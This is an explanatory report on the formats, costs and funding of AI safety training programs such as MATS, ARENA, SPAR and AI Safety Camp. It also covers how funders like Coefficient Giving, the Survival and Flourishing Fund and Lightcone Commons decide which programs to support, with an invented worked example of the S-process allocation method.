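# Funding and cost-effectiveness of AI safety training programs

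## What the programs do and what they spend money on

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including people losing control of them. It includes technical research on how these systems behave and work on the laws and policies that govern them. An AI safety training program is a course, remote project, bootcamp or fellowship whose main purpose is to bring people into this work. The programs take students, software engineers, scientists from other fields and policy professionals, and several accept people new to the subject. Almost none charge a fee, and a few philanthropic funders cover most of their costs.

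### The formats

Online courses are the lightest format. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit with an office in San Francisco, has run free courses since 2022. The shortest is a two-hour introduction that people work through alone. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is more typical, and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Before each session, participants read and write for two or three hours, then each joins about eight others on Zoom for a two-hour discussion led by an AI safety expert. Those who finish can apply for a second course of the same length, in which they attempt a small safety research or engineering project with a mentor. By its own count, BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people.

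Part-time remote projects let newcomers try research under someone who has done it before, often alongside a job or a degree. AI Safety Camp (AISC) has organised such projects since 2018 and now runs a three-month online program in which teams work on projects that the organisers have approved in advance. Each team has a research lead, who picks the members from the applicants. AISC's rules for its 2025 edition required leads to spend at least ten hours a week on the project. For the eleventh edition, from January to April 2026, AISC accepted 19 of 31 proposals in one stream and had about ten more projects on pausing or stopping AI development.

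SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, works on a larger scale. "Alignment" is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Mentees choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, and SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. The round ends with an online Demo Day, where mentees present their results to safety organisations. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects. Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for the next round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

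Bootcamps are full-time, in-person courses. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, trains about 30 people at a time in machine-learning engineering, in a London office shared by several safety organisations. Its ninth round began on October 5, 2026 and lasts five weeks. The first week is an optional review of neural networks, and the second covers transformers (the design behind current language models) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models). The next two weeks cover reinforcement learning and model evaluation, one week each. Participants spend most of this time working through set programming exercises in pairs. In the last week they do a short research project, often replicating a published paper.

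Full-time fellows spend most of their time on research. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) groups participants into teams of three or four for 13 weeks. They spend one week comparing possible projects and twelve writing and submitting a paper, supervised by an experienced researcher. MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) gives each fellow a separate project. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the winter 2027 fellowship lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, in Berkeley or London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a staff member who helps when the work gets stuck. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort, the program's largest. This is far more supervision per person than in a course with one facilitator for eight people. MATS has also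 moved to three cohorts a year.

Many fellows receive a paid extension after their fellowship. MATS offers 6 or 12 more months to fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. It says it accepts about 80% of those who apply, though in its call for autumn 2026 it gave the figure as over 80% of all fellows. A place at MATS can therefore mean 12 weeks of support or well over a year. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, extends strong projects by up to six months.

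People often pass through several of these programs. ARENA reports that some of its alumni went on to MATS, LASR and Pivotal, and BlueDot Impact presents its technical course as preparation for all of them. When someone who has attended several programs takes a job in the field, three or four programs can count the same hire as a success.

### What the money buys

The formats differ widely in price, and much of the difference lies in whether the program supports people while they attend.

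| Program | Cash to the participant | Costs the program covers directly |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, online course | None | Teaching |
| AI Safety Camp, remote project | Small stipends, only when donations allow | Up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing |
| SPAR, remote project | None, apart from Demo Day prizes | Some computing |
| ARENA, bootcamp | None | Travel, visa, housing, meals |
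| LASR Labs, fellowship | £15,000 for 13 weeks | Flights, food, office space |
| MATS, fellowship | $19,200 for 12 weeks | Travel, housing, office space, weekday lunch and dinner, computing |
| MATS, extension | $7,680 a month | Housing, office space, computing |

Stipends are not directly comparable because the programs handle housing differently. LASR participants pay their London rent out of the £15,000, whereas MATS provides housing on top of the stipend. Pivotal pays £6,000 or £8,000, depending on seniority, plus £2,000 towards housing for people who do not already live in London.

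In their retrospective on the winter 2023–24 MATS program, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe a survey that asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would still have attended. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have attended without a stipend. The organisers cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, or $4,800 a month, which made room for about 18 more scholars in a cohort of 63. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not reach people who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, and that alumni already knew how useful the program had been to them. MATS now pays $1,600 a week, which works out at $40 an hour again.

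Computing (usually called "compute" in the field) is the processing power participants use to run and train AI models. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a stipend of $6,400 a month and a computing allowance of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others. The technical limit is two and a half times the stipend, though fellows may spend much less. Kairos had kept computing costs low at SPAR so that it could add mentees cheaply, but it now thinks it should stop keeping them low.

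Every program format has staff costs, and in the cheaper formats they make up most of the budget. When AI Safety Camp sought donations for its eleventh edition, it said that $40,000, plus about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, would let it pay two organisers $30,500 each and host 25 projects. With $70,000, it could add a third organiser and ten more projects. Participants would receive stipends only if it raised $300,000, with $1,500 for a research lead and $1,000 for a team member. Kairos pays its staff much more, advertising base salaries of $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists, and more in expensive cities. It had three employees in January 2026 and now has twelve, and it plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support newer and less experienced mentors.

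Programs also spend money on selecting participants. For its winter 2023–24 program, MATS hired an outside company to test applicants' programming skills, but could afford to test only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. Mentors had to read every application to decide who would take the test.

Pay for teachers and mentors varies. ARENA pays its teaching assistants. SPAR's *Mentor*, a 2025 call for mentors, describes a "volunteer" program, and SPAR's mentors get help with their own research in return. But in Rocket and colleagues' survey, 95% of MATS mentors said that they would take the time for one more scholar from their own projects. Experienced researchers' time is among the most valuable things a program uses, and it may not appear in the accounts.

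### Why participants pay nothing

AI safety programs are less able to rely on fees than commercial coding schools, whose graduates expect to earn the money back. The benefit the programs hope for, fewer disasters from AI, would go mostly to people who never attended, and the organisers want the most able applicants whether or not they have savings. ARENA says it covers housing and travel so that money does not keep any candidate away. Full-time fellows also give up other income. In the 2023–24 MATS program, 21% of scholars named a job at a technology company outside AI safety when asked what they might have been doing that winter without MATS.

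The programs collect no fees, so they depend on grants and donations, with exceptions such as the fellows program that the AI company Anthropic runs itself.

### Kinds of grant

Some grants pay for a single cohort. AI Safety Camp sought up to $126,000 for its twelfth edition's basic operations, mainly the organisers' salaries and support for projects. Donors know what such a grant will fund, but the organisers must raise the money again for the next edition. AI Safety Camp has also accepted gifts of $5,000 or more for particular areas of work. Such restrictions suit a small program badly because most of its costs are shared across projects. An organiser estimated, in an exchange under the eleventh edition's funding appeal, that general communications and logistics took up more than half of the organisers' time.

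General support over several years pays for the whole organisation. The clearest recent case is the $50 million over two years that Kairos raised from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder. Kairos is using the money to expand SPAR and to start a workshops team, an incubator for new organisations and a shared database of promising candidates. The new projects would be hard to charge to a single cohort, and hard to hire for with only three months of funding.

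Funders can also pay individuals directly instead of going through a program. BlueDot Impact makes Rapid Grants and Career Transition Grants, and an upskilling grant pays one person to study or practise research independently. Sometimes a separate organisation pays a program's participants. In 2023–24, MATS supplied housing and an office while AI Safety Support paid the scholars' stipends, so MATS's own spending excludes one of that cohort's largest costs.

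### Runway and counterfactuals

AI Safety Camp asked for $54,000 beyond the cost of its twelfth edition, mainly as runway, so that it could plan further ahead. Runway is how long an organisation can keep going on the money it has. A year earlier, the camp had argued that if its organisers had to leave for other jobs, someone would have to rebuild it from scratch, which would cost more than keeping it going. Saving money for later leaves less to spend on training people now, and MATS favoured training in 2023–24. Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS was unlikely to save much for a later program if the same money could pay for one more scholar in its next one.

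The counterfactual is what would have happened without the program or the grant. Some of what a program or grant pays for may have happened anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds paid for mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, offered to match donations to the eleventh edition of AI Safety Camp dollar for dollar. The camp told donors that if they did not give, SFF would keep the matching money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. Each dollar donated therefore moved a second dollar to the camp from some later use.

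The counterfactual is harder to know for participants, because nobody can observe what they would have done without the program. Of the MATS scholars in 2023–24, 24% thought they might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% thought they might have done it with one. MATS may have improved these scholars' research without being the reason they did it. It may have changed the careers of scholars who would otherwise have stayed at technology companies, though that also relies on their own guesses at the start of the program.

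## Who pays for the programs

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives far more to AI safety training than any other funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures or another donor pays them, so the same grant often appears on both organisations' websites.

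### The main funders

The figures below are for AI safety funding as a whole. Most of this money pays for research and policy work, and only a small part goes to training programs.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Rough estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | First half of the year, doubled |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $30M | Announced range of $20–40M |
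| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Job advertisement |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Rough estimate |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | Estimated share of $1B for all causes |

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, and most of the money in its totals comes from them. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also supports animal welfare and invests for profit. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds academic research. Manifund is a website that publishes every proposal and grant. Some of its money goes through "regrantors", who independently decide what to support. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

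Several of the 2026 figures are little more than guesses. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The $350 million figure is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation's AI program also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so some of its $250 million may go to work that few people would call AI safety. Macroscopic's $100 million may also include other causes.

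The table also counts some money twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has raised about $30 million from several donors in three years, makes some of its grants through Manifund. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which now makes grants too. These overlaps are small compared with the totals.

The largest number in the table is among the least certain. The $400 million for 2025 is the total of public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. It leaves out grants that Coefficient keeps private and includes some work on other risks. An increase to $1 billion in 2026 fits poorly with Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March. He warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some of his teams would spend their time helping to start organisations that could take larger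 grants in 2027 and 2028. He hoped it would rise, and Coefficient may have raised its plans since.

Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants. Berger attributes the increase to a detailed call for research proposals and a faster approval process.

### The share that goes to training

Most of Coefficient Giving's support for training comes from a different fund, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. It covers research fellowships, career support and "field-building", which means growing the community of people and organisations that work on a problem. The fund has made over 250 grants worth more than $400 million since it began. That sum includes support for biosecurity and for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do the most good. Like the $400 million in the table, it is not a total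 for training.

BlueDot Impact received $25,649,888 in general support in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*. The same list includes $1,686,290 for the summer fellowship of PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from other sciences, and $954,911 for ML4Good's bootcamps. Smaller grants went to summer fellowships at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative ($350,000) and the University of Chicago ($244,728). Open Philanthropy also listed $2,344,072 for ERA's 2025 fellowships.

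MATS received two awards in the first half of 2025, totalling about $26 million. They bring training grants to about $57 million, or 14% of Coefficient's $400 million for the year. Counting only half of MATS's two-year grant lowers the share to about 11%. The true share is probably higher, since this count covers only eight awards and leaves out broader field-building grants, such as $6.65 million to the research organisation FAR.AI. About nine-tenths of the $57 million went to MATS and BlueDot Impact.

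Some support reaches programs indirectly. ARENA has held its bootcamps at the London Initiative for Safe AI, which runs a shared office for safety organisations. Open Philanthropy awarded the initiative $1,647,005 in general support for 2025, so ARENA's own budget would understate what philanthropists spend on its participants. AI Safety Camp relies instead on small donations and matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

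### How MATS's funding grew

MATS has the longest public record of grants among the large programs. According to Berger's letter, the record begins in 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the program's forerunner, a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The students wanted a summer program to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Three later grants, totaling $195,000 according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*, paid for two months of research under a mentor. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

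MATS was not yet a separate legal entity, so other organisations received the money and ran parts of the program. The main one was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that held and administered MATS's money as its fiscal sponsor. AI Safety Support, which paid the scholars' stipends in 2023–24, received separate grants. Open Philanthropy paid the AI company Conjecture to provide an office and operations staff for a London extension in 2022.

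Most early awards each funded a single cohort. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* lists a November 2022 award of $2,047,268 for the third cohort. Some later awards had narrower purposes. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* describes an award of $709,567 that let up to ten mentors and scholars continue their research. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists $660,000 for the winter 2024–25 cohort's projects, and its *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists a further $2,321,550 to extend them.

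Open Philanthropy awarded $5,763,638 for the MATS 6.0 and 7.0 cohorts in 2024, through two grants made a month apart to different organisations. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* gives a total of $2,381,609, and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* gives $3,382,029. Both describe the program in the same words, so they are easy to mistake for two versions of one grant. MATS's *Financial Transparency*, which lists donations since it became independent, includes payments of $3,000,000 in June 2024 and $382,029 in November, which add up exactly to the second grant. It leaves out the first, about two-fifths of the total, because that money went to AI Safety Support.

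| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort | Good Ventures |
| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
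| June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | Winter 2023–24 cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | MATS | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | Open Philanthropy |
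| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension | Good Ventures |
| December 2024 | MATS | $660,000 | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 | Good Ventures |
| March 2025 | MATS | $2,321,550 | Project extensions, winter 2024–25 | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | MATS | $23,648,000 | General support for two years | MATS, for the first payment |

The awards from April 2022 to March 2025 total about $19.5 million. The May 2025 grant, at about $23.6 million, was larger than all of them combined. MATS's list of donations supports this figure, as it shows that MATS received $11,823,980 in July 2025, which is within $20 of half the grant.

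The table does not include everything MATS received. MATS's list for 2025 has $20.0 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, about $5.9 million more than the March award and the first half of the May grant combined. Awards and payments can also fall in different years, so adding award figures to payment figures would count some money twice.

### AI companies and governments

AI companies give the independent programs little money, at least in MATS's case, and mostly provide free use of their products. MATS lists about $35,000 in credits from Anthropic in late 2024, $100,000 in credits from Google in November 2025, and $120,000 worth of access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Codex in March 2026. It also received research grants from the AI company Thinking Machines but doesn't state their value. The credits cover some of MATS's computing costs but not rent or staff. Anthropic's larger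 contribution to training is its own fellows program.

Governments have funded the research that follows training. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project with partners that include the Canadian and Australian governments' safety institutes, Anthropic and Microsoft. The project has £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced 60 grants in its first round. The money does not pay for training, though someone who has finished a fellowship might later work on one of these grants.

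Companies and governments still benefit from the programs as employers. Berger writes that MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and government institutes. Philanthropists paid to train these people, and much richer organisations then hired them. Funders may be content with that, since they want the work done wherever it happens. But the employers with the most money have little reason to pay for a service they already receive free.

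### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave mainly to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, which could apply at any time without an introduction. Over nine years from 2017, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each on average. That total is less than the $50 million Kairos has raised for two years, but many organisations and researchers received their first grant from the LTFF.

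The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was part of EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In August 2026 its managers announced that they would close it. One of them explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, but stressed that the others might not share all of these reasons. One reason was that the fund had few rivals in 2017, whereas other funders now make many grants for technical safety, policy and career changes. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a system through which several funders choose grants together.

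Another reason, according to the manager, was that full-time grantmakers have little time to build organisations or do technical work, and so find it hard to form strong views of their own. The manager doubted that a shortage of hours for evaluating proposals was the main obstacle to giving away billions of dollars well, and thought the field had a greater need for people who notice important ideas that others have missed. LTFF had therefore relied on people who spent most of the week building organisations or doing technical work and made grants on the side. The manager conceded that this suited small grants less well, since they take a lot of routine processing.

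The grants that most excited this manager were often to individuals or for-profit companies, or for work close to politics. These grants also created legal risks for CEA and took a disproportionate amount of time, and the manager had begun to choose what to consider with CEA's limits in mind. Upskilling grants are among the difficult cases because a person studying alone is harder to pay than a charity.

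The managers chose to retire the fund's name because its reputation rested on their own judgement, which a new team would not have. Of the remaining $3.7 million or so, they set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, with the LTFF managers making the final decisions. The other $0.9 million goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as LTFF closed. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee on LTFF's money to avoid a conflict of interest. A commenter on the announcement replied that fees were a smaller problem than personal ties, because the field is so small that many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people who award the money.

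The Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, has a full-time leader, Lowe Lundin, who is hiring a second grantmaker. The fund accepts applications at any time from individuals, new organisations and existing ones with a new project. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000. Its seed money would pay for only about 21 grants of LTFF's average size, so it needs other donors soon. It has promised quarterly reports on its grants and response times, the first before the end of 2026, and has asked people to judge it by them.

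The fund will support field-building, but it was set up mainly to help new organisations start, because its staff think the field already has many ways to develop people. It may therefore suit someone planning a new bootcamp better than someone who wants six months to study. BlueDot Impact's Career Transition Grants may take over some of the funding for individual study. BlueDot says it plans to make about $4 million in grants in 2026, while recent estimates put LTFF's spending at around $3 million a year.

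### Depending on one funder

MATS received $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, and 96% of it came from its largest funder, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The two count as one funder here because Open Philanthropy recommends Good Ventures' grants. All other donors gave about $880,000 in total, including $450,000 from BERI and $289,000 from SFF.

A list of donors can make a program look less dependent on one funder than it is. MATS recorded $6.2 million in cash in 2024, with 65% from Open Philanthropy and another $1.5 million from BERI. But much of the BERI money was probably Open Philanthropy's too, because BERI had been holding MATS's money and Open Philanthropy had awarded it $2.6 million for the program in November 2023. MATS's list also omits $3.1 million that AI Safety Support received from Open Philanthropy for MATS in 2024. Including that money, and treating all of BERI's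 payments as Open Philanthropy's, raises Open Philanthropy's share for 2024 to about 92%. By this measure, MATS's dependence on Open Philanthropy hardly changed between the two years, though its own list suggests a large jump.

This dependence has advantages. A two-year grant lets a program hire permanent staff, promise places in cohorts a year away, and spend less time raising money. AI Safety Camp has a wider range of donors but must raise its budget again for each edition.

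MATS's funding is at risk when its two-year grant ends, which will be around the middle of 2027 if the grant began when it was awarded in May 2025. One funder's decision on renewal will then largely determine how many fellows MATS can take. Ryan Kidd, writing on MATS's behalf, described it as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" while asking other donors to pay for larger cohorts, an extra autumn fellowship and a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. If new donors pay only for this expansion, the core program will still depend on the same funder. A cut by that funder would force MATS to shrink its regular fellowship or ask the new donors to pay for something they had not agreed to support.

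Coefficient Giving has also made large grants to most of the obvious alternatives, including BlueDot Impact, Kairos, ERA and PIBBSS. A change in its priorities could therefore affect all of these programs at once, and applicants turned away from one might find fewer places at the others. Coefficient Giving relies on Good Ventures, though less than it used to. In 2025 other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes, more than double what they gave in 2024.

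A dominant funder may also find it hard to stay independent of the organisations it funds. Berger discloses in his letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. She joined after the two-year grant, and nothing suggests that this affected any decision. But when one funder supports so much of a small field, its staff will often have personal ties to grantees, and a program that disagrees with its judgement has few other places to apply.

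The risk of relying on Coefficient depends on whether other funders could replace its grants. The other funders in the first table gave about $140 million to AI safety in 2025. Replacing the $57 million that Coefficient awarded to training programs that year would have taken about 40% of that. If they reach their expected total of about $756 million in 2026, $57 million would be less than 8%. But most of that growth would come from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, and neither has committed to funding training on that scale.

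## How funders choose between programs

A training program that needs money can approach a foundation, apply to an open fund, enter a joint grant round or ask for donations in public. Different people decide in each case, and a request that fails with one funder can succeed with another.

### Foundation staff

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research but also takes applications. Its staff settle on an amount and a purpose before recommending a grant. They may get to know a program over several years, as they did with MATS before its two-year grant.

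A funder can support some parts of an organisation and not others. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) describes two grants totalling $2,960,000 over two years. Most of the money was for the discussion site LessWrong and new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant", a last payment before support ends, for Lightcone's other work. MATS once received an Open Philanthropy grant that covered 12 months of runway but not another cohort, so it still had to raise money to train one.

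Foundation staff can ask for records that a program would not publish, such as what rejected applicants went on to do. Outsiders see much less. Berger's remarks on where MATS alumni work do not show how many would have found such jobs anyway.

### Open applications and the funding bar

Anyone can apply to an open fund, whose staff compare each request with other uses of the money. The funding bar is the lowest value per dollar they will fund. The marginal grant is the one just above the bar, which the fund would drop first if it had slightly less money. If five bootcamps each ask for $100,000 and the fund has $300,000, it must refuse two, even if its staff think all five are good.

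A fund's bar for making grants depends on how much money it has and how soon it must spend it. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one advantage of the managers' plan for LTFF's remaining money was that they could spend it without lowering their bar much.

EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, the successor to LTFF, says it supports training for researchers, among other things, and describes its funding as fast and tolerant of failure. Its staff argue that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens, and that many larger funders mainly consider grants above a certain size. A new bootcamp has no alumni, so the staff must judge its plan and its organizers.

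MATS was once in that position. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which announced an earlier grant program, Habryka listed $316,000 for an eight-week version of MATS among the LTFF and SFF grants he considered particularly good. The new fund rarely gives more than $300,000, so a grant of that size would slightly exceed its usual maximum.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method called the S-Process, in which several evaluators can each back different programs. SFF credits the method's design to Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the "S" stands for "simulation" because the software lets people see where the money would go if the funder trusted different evaluators.

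Each evaluator first estimates how much good each applicant would do with successive amounts of money. The value per dollar usually falls as the grant grows. For example, the first $50,000 might keep a bootcamp open, while the next $50,000 might add a few places. The evaluators then discuss and revise their estimates.

The funder then states how much they value letting each evaluator direct the next dollar. This value also falls as an evaluator receives more money to direct.

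The software allocates the money in small increments. It assigns each increment to the evaluator the funder values most at that point, and then to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that evaluator's list. It then updates the values and repeats until the money runs out. When several funders or evaluators want the same grant, they share its cost. In 2025 the only funder was Tallinn, who could also adjust the final amounts.

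### A worked example

The people, programs and numbers in this example are invented. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, consider a fellowship, a bootcamp and an online course, and give these values to each dollar:

| Use of the money | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, first $90,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Fellowship, next $90,000 | 6 | 1 |
| Bootcamp, first $90,000 | 8 | 9 |
| Bootcamp, next $90,000 | 3 | 5 |
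| Online course, first $90,000 | 4 | 7 |

There are two funders, Ruth with $200,000 and Omar with $100,000. Ruth prefers Ana's judgement until Ana has directed $150,000, and then prefers Ben's. Omar trusts only Ana.

In this example, people who want the same thing split its cost in proportion to their total budgets, which is the rule Habryka (2026) gives for his new platform in *Lightcone Commons*. Ruth has twice as much as Omar, so she pays $100,000 of Ana's first $150,000 and he pays $50,000. Omar's other $50,000 also goes to Ana, and Ruth's other $100,000 goes to Ben. Ana now directs $200,000 and Ben $100,000.

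Ana pays the fellowship's first $90,000 alone, because Ben has better uses for his money. Both want to fund the bootcamp, so they split its first $90,000, with Ana paying $60,000 and Ben $30,000. Ana then puts her last $50,000 into the fellowship, and Ben gives his last $70,000 to the course. The fellowship ends up with $140,000, the bootcamp with $90,000 and the course with $70,000.

Ana's bar is 6 units of good per dollar, because that is what her last dollars achieve, and she rates the course at only 4. The course gets money only because Ben rates it more highly. If Ruth withdrew, Omar's $100,000 would pay for the first $90,000 of the fellowship and $10,000 of the bootcamp. The course would then get nothing, even though nobody had changed their opinion of it.

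The result could still be bad for the course. If the course needs at least $90,000 to run, a $70,000 grant may be useless, and someone has to notice this before the money goes out.

Ben could also gain by hiding his interest in the bootcamp. Ana would then pay for its first $90,000 herself, leaving Ben enough to fund the course in full with $10,000 to spare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, concedes that people can game the method somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. He has been an SFF evaluator four times, and says evaluators there do unusually well at agreeing not to try.

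### What SFF has funded

Three training programs in SFF's 2025 round show that funding can depend heavily on a few evaluators. The Main Track had six evaluators. The Freedom Track, for projects that prevent concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track, for projects that help disadvantaged people, had three each. Evaluators could recommend projects outside their track's theme.

| Program | From Main Track evaluators | From Freedom Track evaluators | Total | Part that depended on matching donations |
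|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $289,000 | None | $289,000 | None |
| AI Safety Camp | None | $200,000 | $200,000 | $110,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |

AI Safety Camp would have received nothing if only the Main Track had existed. The Main Track's evaluators did not necessarily dislike it, since they may have preferred other projects or expected someone else to fund it. SFF also ran a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's values. This method could help a program that many people liked but nobody ranked first, but it gave nothing to any of the three programs.

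PIBBSS's total is three and a half times MATS's, but PIBBSS was guaranteed only $20,000 unless it raised money elsewhere. In its 2025 calculation, SFF gave a boost to applicants who accepted matching pledges by counting the outside donations as part of the grant's effect. This can overstate the benefit, since some of those donors might have given anyway.

The amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can spend varies widely from year to year. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists about $42 million for 2023, including $9.62 million organised by Lightspeed Grants, and about $24 million for 2024, so a program that just missed out in 2024 might have succeeded a year earlier. In 2025 SFF recommended $34.3 million, more than the estimated $10–20 million, which suggests that a strong set of applicants may persuade Tallinn to spend more.

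Even so, the money did not cover every good applicant. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants beyond the money Tallinn had provided, hoping other donors would make them. Mowshowitz would also have been happy for his 2026 choices to receive far more than that round had available.

A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for a program that must book housing for its next cohort. SFF closed applications for its 2026 Main Round on April 22 and expected to announce recommendations in September. To provide money sooner, people SFF calls "speculators" can approve a smaller grant in advance, and most organisations have the money within a month of approval. In 2025, MATS received $95,000 this way and AI Safety Camp received $20,000.

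An application without one of these early grants rarely reaches the evaluators. Even so, more than 200 applications reached them in 2026, and Mowshowitz felt the process was "clearly breaking down". SFF expects evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round, or nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. With so little time, evaluators can hardly check a program's claims about its alumni, and they probably rely heavily on what they already know about the people who run it.

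### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's Lightcone Commons opens the S-process to any funder who gives away at least $100,000 a year. He expects the first round to distribute $15–25 million and later rounds to follow about every three months. Tallinn has tentatively offered $10 million if other funders match it, and Dustin Moskovitz about $5 million. Recommendations from the first round are due by October 23, 2026.

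The platform's evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise, and applicants no longer need an early grant to reach evaluators. Matching pledges get no automatic boost. Unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the platform lets individuals apply without first finding a charity to hold their money, so it suits upskilling grants better.

The required part of the application covers the project, the use of the money, the people involved and some logistical details. Training programs do not have to report where their alumni went or what those alumni would have done without the program. Evaluators can ask for this information, but they can also fund a program because they trust its organisers.

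Lightcone's staff give each application several ratings from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. One reader of the announcement asked whether this would let the staff influence which applications get funded. Evaluators don't have to follow the ratings, but those short of time may never open one-star applications.

Another reader objected that applicants would wait two to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that after the first round, the average wait would be closer to two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two or three weeks. Under the dates he first published, a program that applied on August 24, just after the first deadline, would not hear back until late January.

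Some applicants may get money sooner from a "direct grantor", who has a budget from a funder to spend without waiting for a funding round. Suppose a direct grantor gives a bootcamp $10,000, and the bootcamp is then awarded $50,000 in the next round. $10,000 of the award repays the grantor's budget, and the bootcamp receives the other $40,000. If the bootcamp is awarded nothing, it keeps the $10,000 and the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller. Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within a week or two, but expects few direct grants in the first round.

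### Public pledges on Manifund

On Manifund, a program publishes its funding request and anyone can pledge money towards it. The organisers set a minimum, and donors pay only if total pledges reach it. This helps in cases like the course that needed $90,000 and got $70,000, because donors keep their money if a project cannot raise enough to start. The organisers have to choose the minimum carefully, because if it is too high, they could lose pledges they could have used.

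Regrantors also choose between programs, using a donor's money. A program has to convince only one regrantor and can receive funding within days.

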